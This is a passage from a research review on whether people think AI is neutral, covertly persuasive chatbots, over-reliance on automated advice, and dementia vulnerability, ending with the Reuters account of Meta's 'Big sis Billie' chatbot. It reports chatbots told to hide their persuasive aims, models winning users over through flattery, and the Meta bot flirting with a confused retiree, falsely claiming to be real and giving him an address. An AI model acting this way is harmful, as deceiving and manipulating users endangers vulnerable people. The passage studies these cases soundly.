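Recent national figures are lower. In 2026, 38% of Britons trusted AI not to discriminate (Ipsos, *The British reserve*, 2026), and 40% of New Zealanders trusted it to be free from bias (Ipsos, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, 2026). Both countries may be unusually sceptical. Britons are also less willing than the international average to trust companies that use AI with their personal data. These figures rule out the claim that nearly everyone thinks machines are neutral, but they don't show that the 2024 comparison has reversed, because trust in people could be even lower.

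People use AI tools even when they distrust them, as Ipsos' report on an American survey, *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway*, states in its title. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, although people still preferred humans to make consequential decisions.

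The survey questions are also about a different kind of bias. People can doubt that AI treats every ethnic group fairly without suspecting that their chatbot is designed to sell them something. Across 32 countries, 46% of people told Ipsos they would trust a generative AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers. Many people evidently care about this influence when a pollster mentions it, but they get no such reminder from a chatbot that hides its sponsor. National averages also can't show whether older or less educated people are more likely to think machines are neutral.

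### Chatbots with a political slant

Politics is a convenient topic for testing whether people notice a chatbot's bias, because researchers can give the chatbot a known slant and guess which users will disagree with it. Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The researchers didn't mention bias until the end.

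In one task, people asked the chatbot about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. Four out of five began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine. In the other task, they played a mayor who had to divide money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed their plan to the chatbot, discussed its comments and submitted a final version.

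In both tasks, people moved towards the chatbot's politics, even when those went against their own party's. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal one gave education 5.0 points more and cut public safety by 6.6. The effect did not appear in every comparison. On topics that liberals usually support, for instance, the liberal chatbot moved people no further than the neutral one did, because the neutral one had already moved people from both parties in a liberal direction.

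The chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques whatever their slant, but raised different considerations, such as the safety of citizens or a more equal society. This sort of bias is hard to detect because every sentence can be reasonable and the user would have to notice what was missing.

Among people who talked to a slanted chatbot, 54% recognised afterwards that it was biased, but their views had shifted about as much as the views of those who did not. If the four-step mechanism fully explained the shift, people who recognised the bias should have shifted less.

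About 100 people noticed the slant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from noticing, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. People may also have noticed only near the end, or because their chatbot had been especially insistent, in which case they might have moved even further if they hadn't noticed. They may also have recognised the slant without knowing that somebody put it there on purpose. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons, which fits poorly with the Norwegian result. Neither study assigned knowledge at random, so neither can show what effect teaching people about AI would have.

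Models can also shift opinions in ordinary political conversation. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), participants leaned more towards Joe Biden after talking to language models about the American election. Trump supporters and neutral participants who shifted towards Biden often thanked the models for their insights.

### Does the belief make people easier to influence?

People who think AI is neutral might be easier for it to persuade, but a correlation between the two would not show that the belief is the cause, because being persuaded can also improve someone's opinion of AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people persuaded by a model came to view AI more favourably, while those who resisted came to view it less favourably. To test whether the belief makes people easier to persuade, researchers have to change what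 people believe about AI while keeping the message the same.

The simplest way to test whether people find a message more persuasive when they think a machine wrote it is to change the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100. Messages with the AI label raised support by 1.0 point less than those with the human label (95% confidence interval −2.9 to 0.8) and 0.1 points more than those with no label. Neither difference was statistically significant.

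If people gave machines extra credit for neutrality, the AI label should have helped. In several other studies, it did harm:

- In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people who were judging arguments trusted those with a human label more than those with an AI label.
- Ballot and colleagues, whose work *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes, had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Belief in the theories fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human.
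- Karinshak and colleagues found that people rated AI-written messages in favour of vaccination above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but preferred the agency's once they knew the sources, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

Other studies support Gallegos and colleagues' finding that the label matters little. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated AI-written relationship advice above human advice whatever the label, although 31% of participants failed a question about what they had been told. People can also pick up a machine's bias without knowing it is a machine. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people worked with a biased AI system that they took for another participant. Their own judgments still moved toward its bias,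 with "more sad" answers rising from 50.5% to 55.3%.

Perceived neutrality clearly worked in the machine's favour in only one of these label studies. *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* reports four experiments, with 2,061 people in all, on messages that contradicted the reader's position on a divisive issue. Readers considered AI less biased than a human source and less intent on persuading them, and they were more receptive to its messages. The psychologist Zakary Tormala explains in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that people often don't want to listen when another person is trying to win them over. Being receptive is a plausible first stage of changing one's mind, but it is not the same thing.

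The results are mixed because a label that says "AI" changes several beliefs at once. It may suggest fairness and expertise, but also rigidity, and these impressions can cancel out. The balance probably depends on the subject. For example, a reader who expects a political opponent to be biased may welcome a machine, while a patient may prefer a doctor. Label experiments therefore test the overall reputation of AI, and only indirectly the belief that it is neutral.

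### Telling people about the motive

A better test keeps the source the same and varies what people know about its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran such a test in July 2026 with 1,500 British adults and a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6. Each participant had a short conversation with the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign and was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

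People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position. Those who saw a prominent AI label moved about as much, 13.1 points. The label added no new information, because at least 98% of each group knew that they had been talking to an AI. A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. They moved only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

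This is the strongest evidence for the first two steps of the mechanism. All participants had heard that a campaign was behind the conversation, so they could have worked out that the chatbot had an agenda. Apparently many did not, or did not apply it to what they were reading, until someone spelled it out. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the motive from that of the order to conceal it, and people may have reacted mainly to the attempt at concealment.

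In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) changed beliefs about neutrality more directly. Their 2,144 American participants each held a view that most economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, which was instructed not to invent evidence, then tried to change their minds in three exchanges.

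Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed and that the head of OpenAI, Sam Altman, had links to that party. For them the fall was 0.86, a reduction in persuasion of

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

The share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. These people wrote and argued more than the others, so they had not simply stopped listening.

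A general warning had no detectable effect. People read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to correct them, and that they should treat these systems as helpful tools rather than final authorities. Many chatbots carry similar notices. Readers don't learn from such a warning which way the bias runs, so it is hard for them to know which sentences to doubt.

The 28% may overstate the effect of neutrality alone. Telling Democrats that a chatbot favours Republicans makes it seem like an opponent as well as biased, and the way people argued back suggests party loyalty played a part. A neutral-seeming chatbot that secretly earned a commission would not provoke that loyalty.

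These two experiments make it likely that people are easier to influence when they assume a machine has no motive. But chatbots can also influence people who don't assume this. About half of the chatbot's effect remained in the British experiment, and about 72% in the American one. Arguments and large amounts of information work even on people who know that somebody is trying to persuade them.

Suspicion can also do harm. In the American experiment, the chatbot was correcting people's mistakes, and the warning made people keep them. A patient who decides that every chatbot is serving a drug company may reject accurate advice about a dangerous combination of medicines. Suspicion of the right chatbot on the right subject would help, but it is much harder to teach.

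### Older people and people with cognitive impairment

Gallegos and colleagues ran the one label experiment that reports on age. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points, so they did not turn out to be more credulous about machines. Education made no difference. But the participants were paid online survey takers, who may have little in common with a housebound person of eighty-five.

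None of these experiments tested the belief in people with cognitive impairment, and their details give some reason to think that the results would not carry over. A warning worked when people read it, understood whose interests it described, kept it in mind during the conversation and came up with counterarguments. Even healthy adults did not always do all of this. Minutes after the American conversations, only 76% to 80% of participants could correctly say which bias the researchers had mentioned, if any. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, a study of nutrition texts, only 41.5% of those in the AI condition correctly identified the source as AI.

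Someone with a poor memory could forget a warning about biased software halfway through the conversation, while the chatbot's tone continues to reassure them. Some people with dementia may never form the belief that machines are neutral, because they would first have to know that they are talking to a machine. A person who takes the chatbot for a kind young woman at the bank would trust it for a different reason, and the warning would mean nothing to them.

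## When people trust automated systems too much

Chatbots make mistakes even when nobody is using them to push an agenda, and the harm from a mistake depends largely on whether the user acts on it. Over-trust means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Believing that machines are neutral, being in a hurry, and having nobody else to ask can all contribute to it.

### Measuring over-trust

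The simplest measure is how often people accept a system's advice, but this mixes good decisions with bad ones. Researchers therefore use two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted / wrong advice given

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / right advice given

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines and gets 80 right. Two people, Anna and Ben, each decide whether to accept each answer, and choose the opposite when they reject it.

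| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 76% |
| Over-reliance rate | 90% | 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 10% |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 74 | 88 |

Anna accepts wrong answers exactly as often as right ones, even though her overall acceptance rate looks reasonable for a fairly accurate chatbot. Accepting every answer would have given her 80 correct decisions, more than she actually made. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly points out that people who follow an accurate system on every question may score well but are only complying with it.

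A high over-reliance rate doesn't always mean the user is being foolish. If Anna can't tell right answers from wrong ones and has no better adviser, accepting every answer is the best she can do on average. But some mistakes do more harm than others, and one of the 20 wrong answers might concern a fatal combination of drugs.

In many experiments, people first answer alone, then see an automated system's advice and answer again. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses this design, which separates people who gave up a right answer from people who would have been wrong anyway. The method requires questions with known answers, so it can't produce an over-reliance rate for advice about which child should inherit a house. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the few studies of reliance on language models had mostly asked people to judge whether factual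 statements were true.

### Following and failing to notice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system did not flag. Psychologists studied it in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots became common. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it, often after too many false alarms).

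In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that measured both forms of automation bias. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the instruments were always right.

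On average, students with the automated aid followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or about 65%. They also missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events.

The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor way to predict what they will do. The aid was useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events and those without it to about 84.

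Users' failure to notice what a system leaves out is harder to study with chatbots. For example, a woman with kidney disease might ask whether she can take a new painkiller with her other tablets, and the chatbot might answer accurately about the tablets but never ask about her kidneys. The answer contains no false statement, so an experiment that counted wrong advice would miss the error.

### The evacuation study

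In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which led volunteers one at a time to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

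Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a main experiment in which all 26 people followed a robot during an emergency, including the half who had already seen it go wrong. Further tests brought the total to 42 volunteers, most of them students. In some of these tests, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

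The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the back exit was real and taking it was not plainly a mistake. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also suggested that people may have known they were in no danger, wanted to be polite or thought the experiment required them to follow the robot. Still, it is striking that people ignored the robot's poor performance, which they had seen a few minutes earlier.

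### Clinicians given faulty advice

Doctors have the knowledge to check medical advice, so they may resist errors better than patients do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

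When an automated system suggested the right rating for a mammogram, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly and very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped a lot, but very experienced radiologists still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly after a wrong suggestion.

Training people to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

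Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for doctors whose recommendations had no deliberate errors. After statistical adjustment, the average gap across all six cases was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the gap on those averaged about 28 points.

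### Members of the public

Patients have to describe their symptoms as well as judge the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache during an evening out. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

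When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher in the group without a model. Each group chose the right course of action in roughly 43% of cases.

Over-trust explains only part of this failure. In more than half of a sample of 30 conversations, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Users also missed good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their answers. Users were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions, since 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those the users listed.

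In one case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone who is wrongly told to lie down can't discover the error by reading the reply more carefully.

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions, but newer products still make dangerous mistakes. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which the product advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. A patient whose husband plays down the symptoms might then get similar advice from the chatbot and mistake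 it for an independent opinion.

### Learning from a chatbot's record

Users can stop following a chatbot if they learn that it is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do learn this. They ran four experiments with GPT-4.5, using objectively answerable questions on subjects such as physics and probability. In the third experiment, students answered 30 questions alone and then discussed five of them with the model. The researchers assigned the answers the model had to argue for, so that it was either always right or always wrong on the first four questions. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer the student had given. Students were, on average, 95% sure of these answers.

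The table shows how many students the model talked out of that right answer.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

In the experiments without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference, and the students trusted it from the first conversation onward. Most real advice is given under similar conditions, because people ask chatbots about things they don't know and may not learn for months, if ever, whether the answer was right.

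Feedback protected students from a model with a bad record, but it made them more likely to follow the one error of a model with a good record. A more accurate model may therefore protect users less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, and its users have noticed and follow 21% of its errors. They act on about 4.2 errors in every 100 answers. If its error rate falls to 5% and its users come to follow 67% of its errors, they act on about 3.4. Cutting the error rate by three quarters reduces the harm from wrong advice by only a fifth. The 20% and 5% error rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of following more good advice.

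The model persuaded 42% of students when it could discuss the question with them and 17% when it only stated an answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. In the first experiment, students who had seen the model fail repeatedly knew that it was often wrong, but thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely. In the fourth experiment, participants accepted the model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time.

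The students in the first three experiments were about 21 years old on average, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. Their conversations lasted five minutes at most, and nothing important depended on them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a study that allowed checking. Its 77 participants worked on everyday tasks, including planning a trip, with a model whose replies contained planted errors, and they had a search engine on the same screen. Even so, according to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the people who relied most on the model copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted false information after hesitating over it.

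Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), call this "cognitive surrender". In their experiment with 359 people, those who consulted a chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, as Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that people working alone got about 46% of answers right, compared with 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when its advice was wrong.

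### Who over-trusts

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed faulty advice more often if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoy thinking hard resisted best, and their participants were easier to persuade when less sure of their own answers. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found that clinicians who were experts or more self-confident were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

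Evidence is mixed on whether older people trust automated systems more than younger people do. According to *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, laboratory studies have generally found that older adults depend too much on imperfect automation. One proposed reason is that weaker working memory makes it harder to recognise an error, remember how often the system has failed and think of an alternative. The same article reports that older people had more negative opinions of self-driving cars in surveys. But in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, older pedestrians had more trust than younger ones in the signals that automated vehicles display to people crossing the road.

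Studies of language models give a different picture:

- In *When AI Persuades* (2026), older people lowered their trust when an explanation was misleading, while the youngest hardly distinguished misleading explanations from sound ones.
- In *Personality over Precision* (2025), trust in ChatGPT was highest among people aged 30 to 40.
- *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found no significant difference in trust in AI between 74 older and 56 younger adults, although only 12% of the older group had ever used a language model, compared with 84% of the younger.

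The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Several asked people about their trust, but people can follow an aid even when they underrate it, as the students in the NASA experiment did. An older person may distrust chatbots in general but still accept a particular answer because checking it is hard. Older people who volunteer for studies may also be healthier than those who don't. If working memory is the cause, a study that measured both working memory and over-reliance in the same people would be more useful than another comparison of age groups.

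There is less evidence on stress and fatigue. Researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute suspected that time pressure had led people to treat the robot as an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. This suggests that urgency can override distrust, but the studies differed in other ways. Shaw and Nave varied time pressure directly and found that faulty advice lowered accuracy with or without it. They found the same when they varied incentives.

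Researchers can set a time limit on a task, but they can't subject participants to bereavement or a month of poor sleep. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study imagined their symptoms, so the study didn't capture the fear that real symptoms cause. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to a system as its output becomes harder to verify. This is an indirect reason to expect tired or ill people to rely too much on such systems.

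### Why warnings and explanations often disappoint

General warnings have not worked well. The NASA students knew that their aid could fail, the Pakistani doctors had spent 20 hours learning about AI, and Jones and colleagues told their participants that the adviser might not always be correct. All three groups still followed a lot of wrong advice.

One reason is that a warning helps only if people can use it to find the errors. Suppose someone tells Anna that 20 of the chatbot's 100 answers are wrong but not which ones, and she rejects 20 at random. On average, she would reject 16 right answers and only four wrong ones. She would then make 64 + 4 = 68 correct decisions, instead of the 80 she would make by accepting everything.

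*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes an experiment in which 175 students classified imaginary tissue samples by the colour of their cells, with help from an AI system. Some read that the system was 20% wrong, some that it was 80% correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The warning about error made students less likely to adopt the system's bias. It may have worked because they could see the colours for themselves, whereas a patient who asks about two medicines has no similar way to check the answer.

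A model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, so people who rely on explanations to check answers can be misled. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Si and colleagues in which explanations from ChatGPT lowered people's accuracy when the answer was wrong. Other researchers have found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, so the effect probably depends on the type of explanation and the reader's knowledge.

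*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared types of AI explanation in a study of 101 American radiologists and 20 real cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were not statistically significantly more accurate than the group without AI. When the model's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis 80% of the time.

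Spitzer and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning from a model helps doctors catch its errors. Radiologists who saw this reasoning followed diagnoses that were both wrong and wrongly explained 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The model was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, and was wrong on only four of the 20 cases, so there were few errors to catch. The benefit may have come largely from helping doctors accept good advice. A patient would benefit less from such reasoning than a radiologist with 14 years of experience.

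*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* found that showing people how confident a system was did not make their use of it more accurate. Confidence scores help people tell good answers from bad only if the bad answers score lower, and a system may give a high score to a mistake it doesn't detect.

A rating from outside the system has worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. Its recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a score and a coloured traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the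 others. In the earlier trial, planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by about 14 points, so the ratings may have prevented around half of that drop, though the two trials used different models.

The traffic light shows people which answers to check. Suppose it turned red for 15 of the 20 wrong answers to Anna's questions and for 8 of the 80 right ones. By rejecting every red answer and accepting the rest, she could make 72 + 15 = 87 correct decisions without knowing anything about medicine. We can't tell from the trial whether the light or the general accuracy figure helped the doctors. Also, three models that learned from similar text may all miss the same error.

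Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, for instance by asking them to commit to an answer first. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance. But it takes effort, and many people turn to a chatbot because they lack energy or don't know where to start.

In a study of simulated flight crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a system's wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events it failed to announce. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. A daughter who helps her father use a medication app may add little protection if both of them wait for its reminders, and more if she counts the tablets.

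## What dementia changes

Dementia is a decline in memory, judgement or other mental abilities that prevents a person from living independently. Mild cognitive impairment is a smaller, measurable decline that still lets the person manage daily life. Both can weaken a person's defences against manipulation, but seldom all of them at once.

### Five defences

Suppose the widower now has early Alzheimer's disease, and the chatbot he talks to every evening keeps recommending that he leave his house to his daughter.

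A user's simplest defence against manipulation is to remember what the chatbot said before. If it argued last week for splitting his estate equally and now argues against it, he has a reason to doubt it. Alzheimer's disease usually damages memory of recent events early on, so he may start each conversation with no memory of the last one, while the chatbot may have a complete record. If someone tells him he agreed to a new will yesterday, he can't be sure he didn't. With mild impairment, he might remember the conversation but not its details, which a page of notes could fill in.

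He also needs to know where his beliefs came from. People often remember a claim after forgetting who made it. If he believes that his son is after his money, he may not know whether he saw evidence, heard it from his daughter or read it in a chatbot's reply. Learning that the chatbot is unreliable would then help him little, because he couldn't tell which beliefs to doubt. This can happen without dementia too. Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024) point out in *Age differences in trust and fraud* that the cognitive decline of ordinary ageing makes false memories more likely.

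To notice a contradiction, a person has to keep two statements in mind and compare them. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* cites research in which older people with weaker memory and slower thinking reported being more susceptible to scams. It also cites a study in which people with weaker executive function (the ability to plan, concentrate and hold back a first response) were worse at detecting deception, especially after the age of 80.

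Dementia can impair the social skill of judging other people's motives while memory is still good. In frontotemporal dementia, which affects the front and sides of the brain, social judgement often changes early. A person with this condition might remember a conversation clearly and still see nothing odd in a stranger's sudden affection. In Alzheimer's disease, a reduced ability to detect deceit may also be among the first signs, according to Rush University.

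Asking someone else makes up for many failures of the other four defences, because a daughter or a nurse can remember and compare on the person's behalf. But the widower has to realise he has something to ask about, and dementia often makes people less aware of their own impairment. He may also keep quiet for fear that his family will take over his money. If he does ask, he would naturally turn to his daughter, who stands to gain from the answer.

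People with the same diagnosis differ a great deal. Someone with Lewy body dementia may also be alert in the morning and confused by evening, so one conversation with a chatbot is a poor guide to how they will respond in the next. Severe impairment can protect people from some kinds of manipulation. A woman who can no longer use her phone can't transfer her savings with it, and a man who forgets a chatbot's suggestion within a minute may never act on it. The people most exposed may be those whose judgement has weakened but who still run their own affairs.

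### Evidence from scams

Research on scams gives some idea of how well these defences work in practice. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023), 644 older adults went through a mock scam in which someone posed as a government official. About one in six (16.4%) engaged without scepticism, and nearly three quarters of those gave away personal information. People with lower cognition were more vulnerable, as were those who knew less about finance or scams. But many who engaged had no cognitive impairment.

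*A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond* cites evidence that people with mild cognitive impairment are more likely to fall victim to scams than others their age, and that people with Alzheimer's disease commonly fall for telephone or email scams. Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021) came to a similar conclusion about mild decline in *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*.

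Susceptibility can also come before any diagnosis. Boyle, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*, followed 1,092 older people without dementia for five years on average, and 188 of them developed Alzheimer's dementia. At the start, everyone had answered five questions about matters such as whether they stay on the phone with unknown callers and whether they think offers can be too good to be true. The researchers modelled the age of diagnosis, T, as

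log T = β₀ + β·s + other terms

where s is the average answer, from 1 to 7, and a higher score means more susceptibility. They estimated β at −0.039, so each extra point went with a diagnosis about 4% earlier. A person at the 90th percentile scored 3.6 and one at the 10th percentile scored 1.6. Two points multiply the expected age by e^(−0.078), or about 0.925, which brings it down from 98 to 91.

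These ages are estimates from a model, since most participants had not developed dementia by the end. The gap was almost as large among the 770 people whose cognition was intact at the start. Boyle and colleagues conclude that early changes in the brain may weaken judgement before ordinary tests detect any problem. If so, some people are already easier to deceive while they, their families and their doctors think they are well. The questionnaire correlated only weakly with performance on 19 cognitive tests (−0.27), so a good score on a memory test is poor evidence that someone can resist a scam.

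Other results don't fit a simple rule that more impairment means more susceptibility:

- *Practical judgment in aging* compared 30 unimpaired people, 33 who felt that their memory was getting worse and 30 with mild cognitive impairment. The groups did not differ in susceptibility to scams.
- Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, found that age did not predict which of 304 Americans would later report fraud. Their average age was about 62, only 19 reported fraud, and the analysis did not include cognition.

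*Practical judgment in aging* is a small study, but its result makes sense if independence keeps people exposed to scams. A man with mild impairment who answers his own phone and pays his own bills encounters more of them than one whose daughter does both for him. Susceptibility can therefore rise while exposure falls as dementia progresses.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters investigation, describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, known to his friends as Bue. It draws on interviews with his family and the full transcript of his chats with the chatbot, which they shared.

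Bue had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically but never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. He had no dementia diagnosis when he died, and nobody knows whether he would have received one.

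Apart from his wife and children, his main social contact was Facebook, where he often wrote to friends in Thailand late at night. In the same inbox, he began talking to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot with the picture of a young woman. Users create most of the characters on Meta's platforms, but Meta created this one itself, as a variant of an earlier character based on the celebrity Kendall Jenner.

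The transcript is only about a thousand words long and opens with a notice that AI generates the messages and that some may be inaccurate or inappropriate. The chatbot's first few messages pushed this notice off the screen. The letters "AI" remained in small type under the chatbot's name, but a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside its picture.

Bue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. His daughter, Julie, says every message from the chatbot after that was very flirtatious. Bue addressed it as his sister and said it should visit him in the United States. It replied that he was making it blush and asked whether he meant a sisterly visit or something more.

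His messages were often garbled. He told the chatbot that he liked it, and that he had had a stroke and was confused. A stranger who read this might have slowed down or asked who was looking after him, but the chatbot continued as before. When he wrote that he was not going to die before they met, it said its feelings for him went beyond sisterly love.

Bue still had some judgement at this point. He suggested that they wait and see, and meet first. When the chatbot offered to come to New Jersey that weekend, he put it off and suggested visiting it instead. It answered that it lived only 20 minutes away by car and could leave its door unlocked. Bue had begun by inviting it to the United States, as if it lived abroad, but he doesn't remark on how close it now claimed to be in any of the messages Horwitz quotes.

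But he repeatedly asked whether it was real. It answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he then asked where it lived, it gave him a door code and an address, 123 Main Street, Apartment 404, in New York, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

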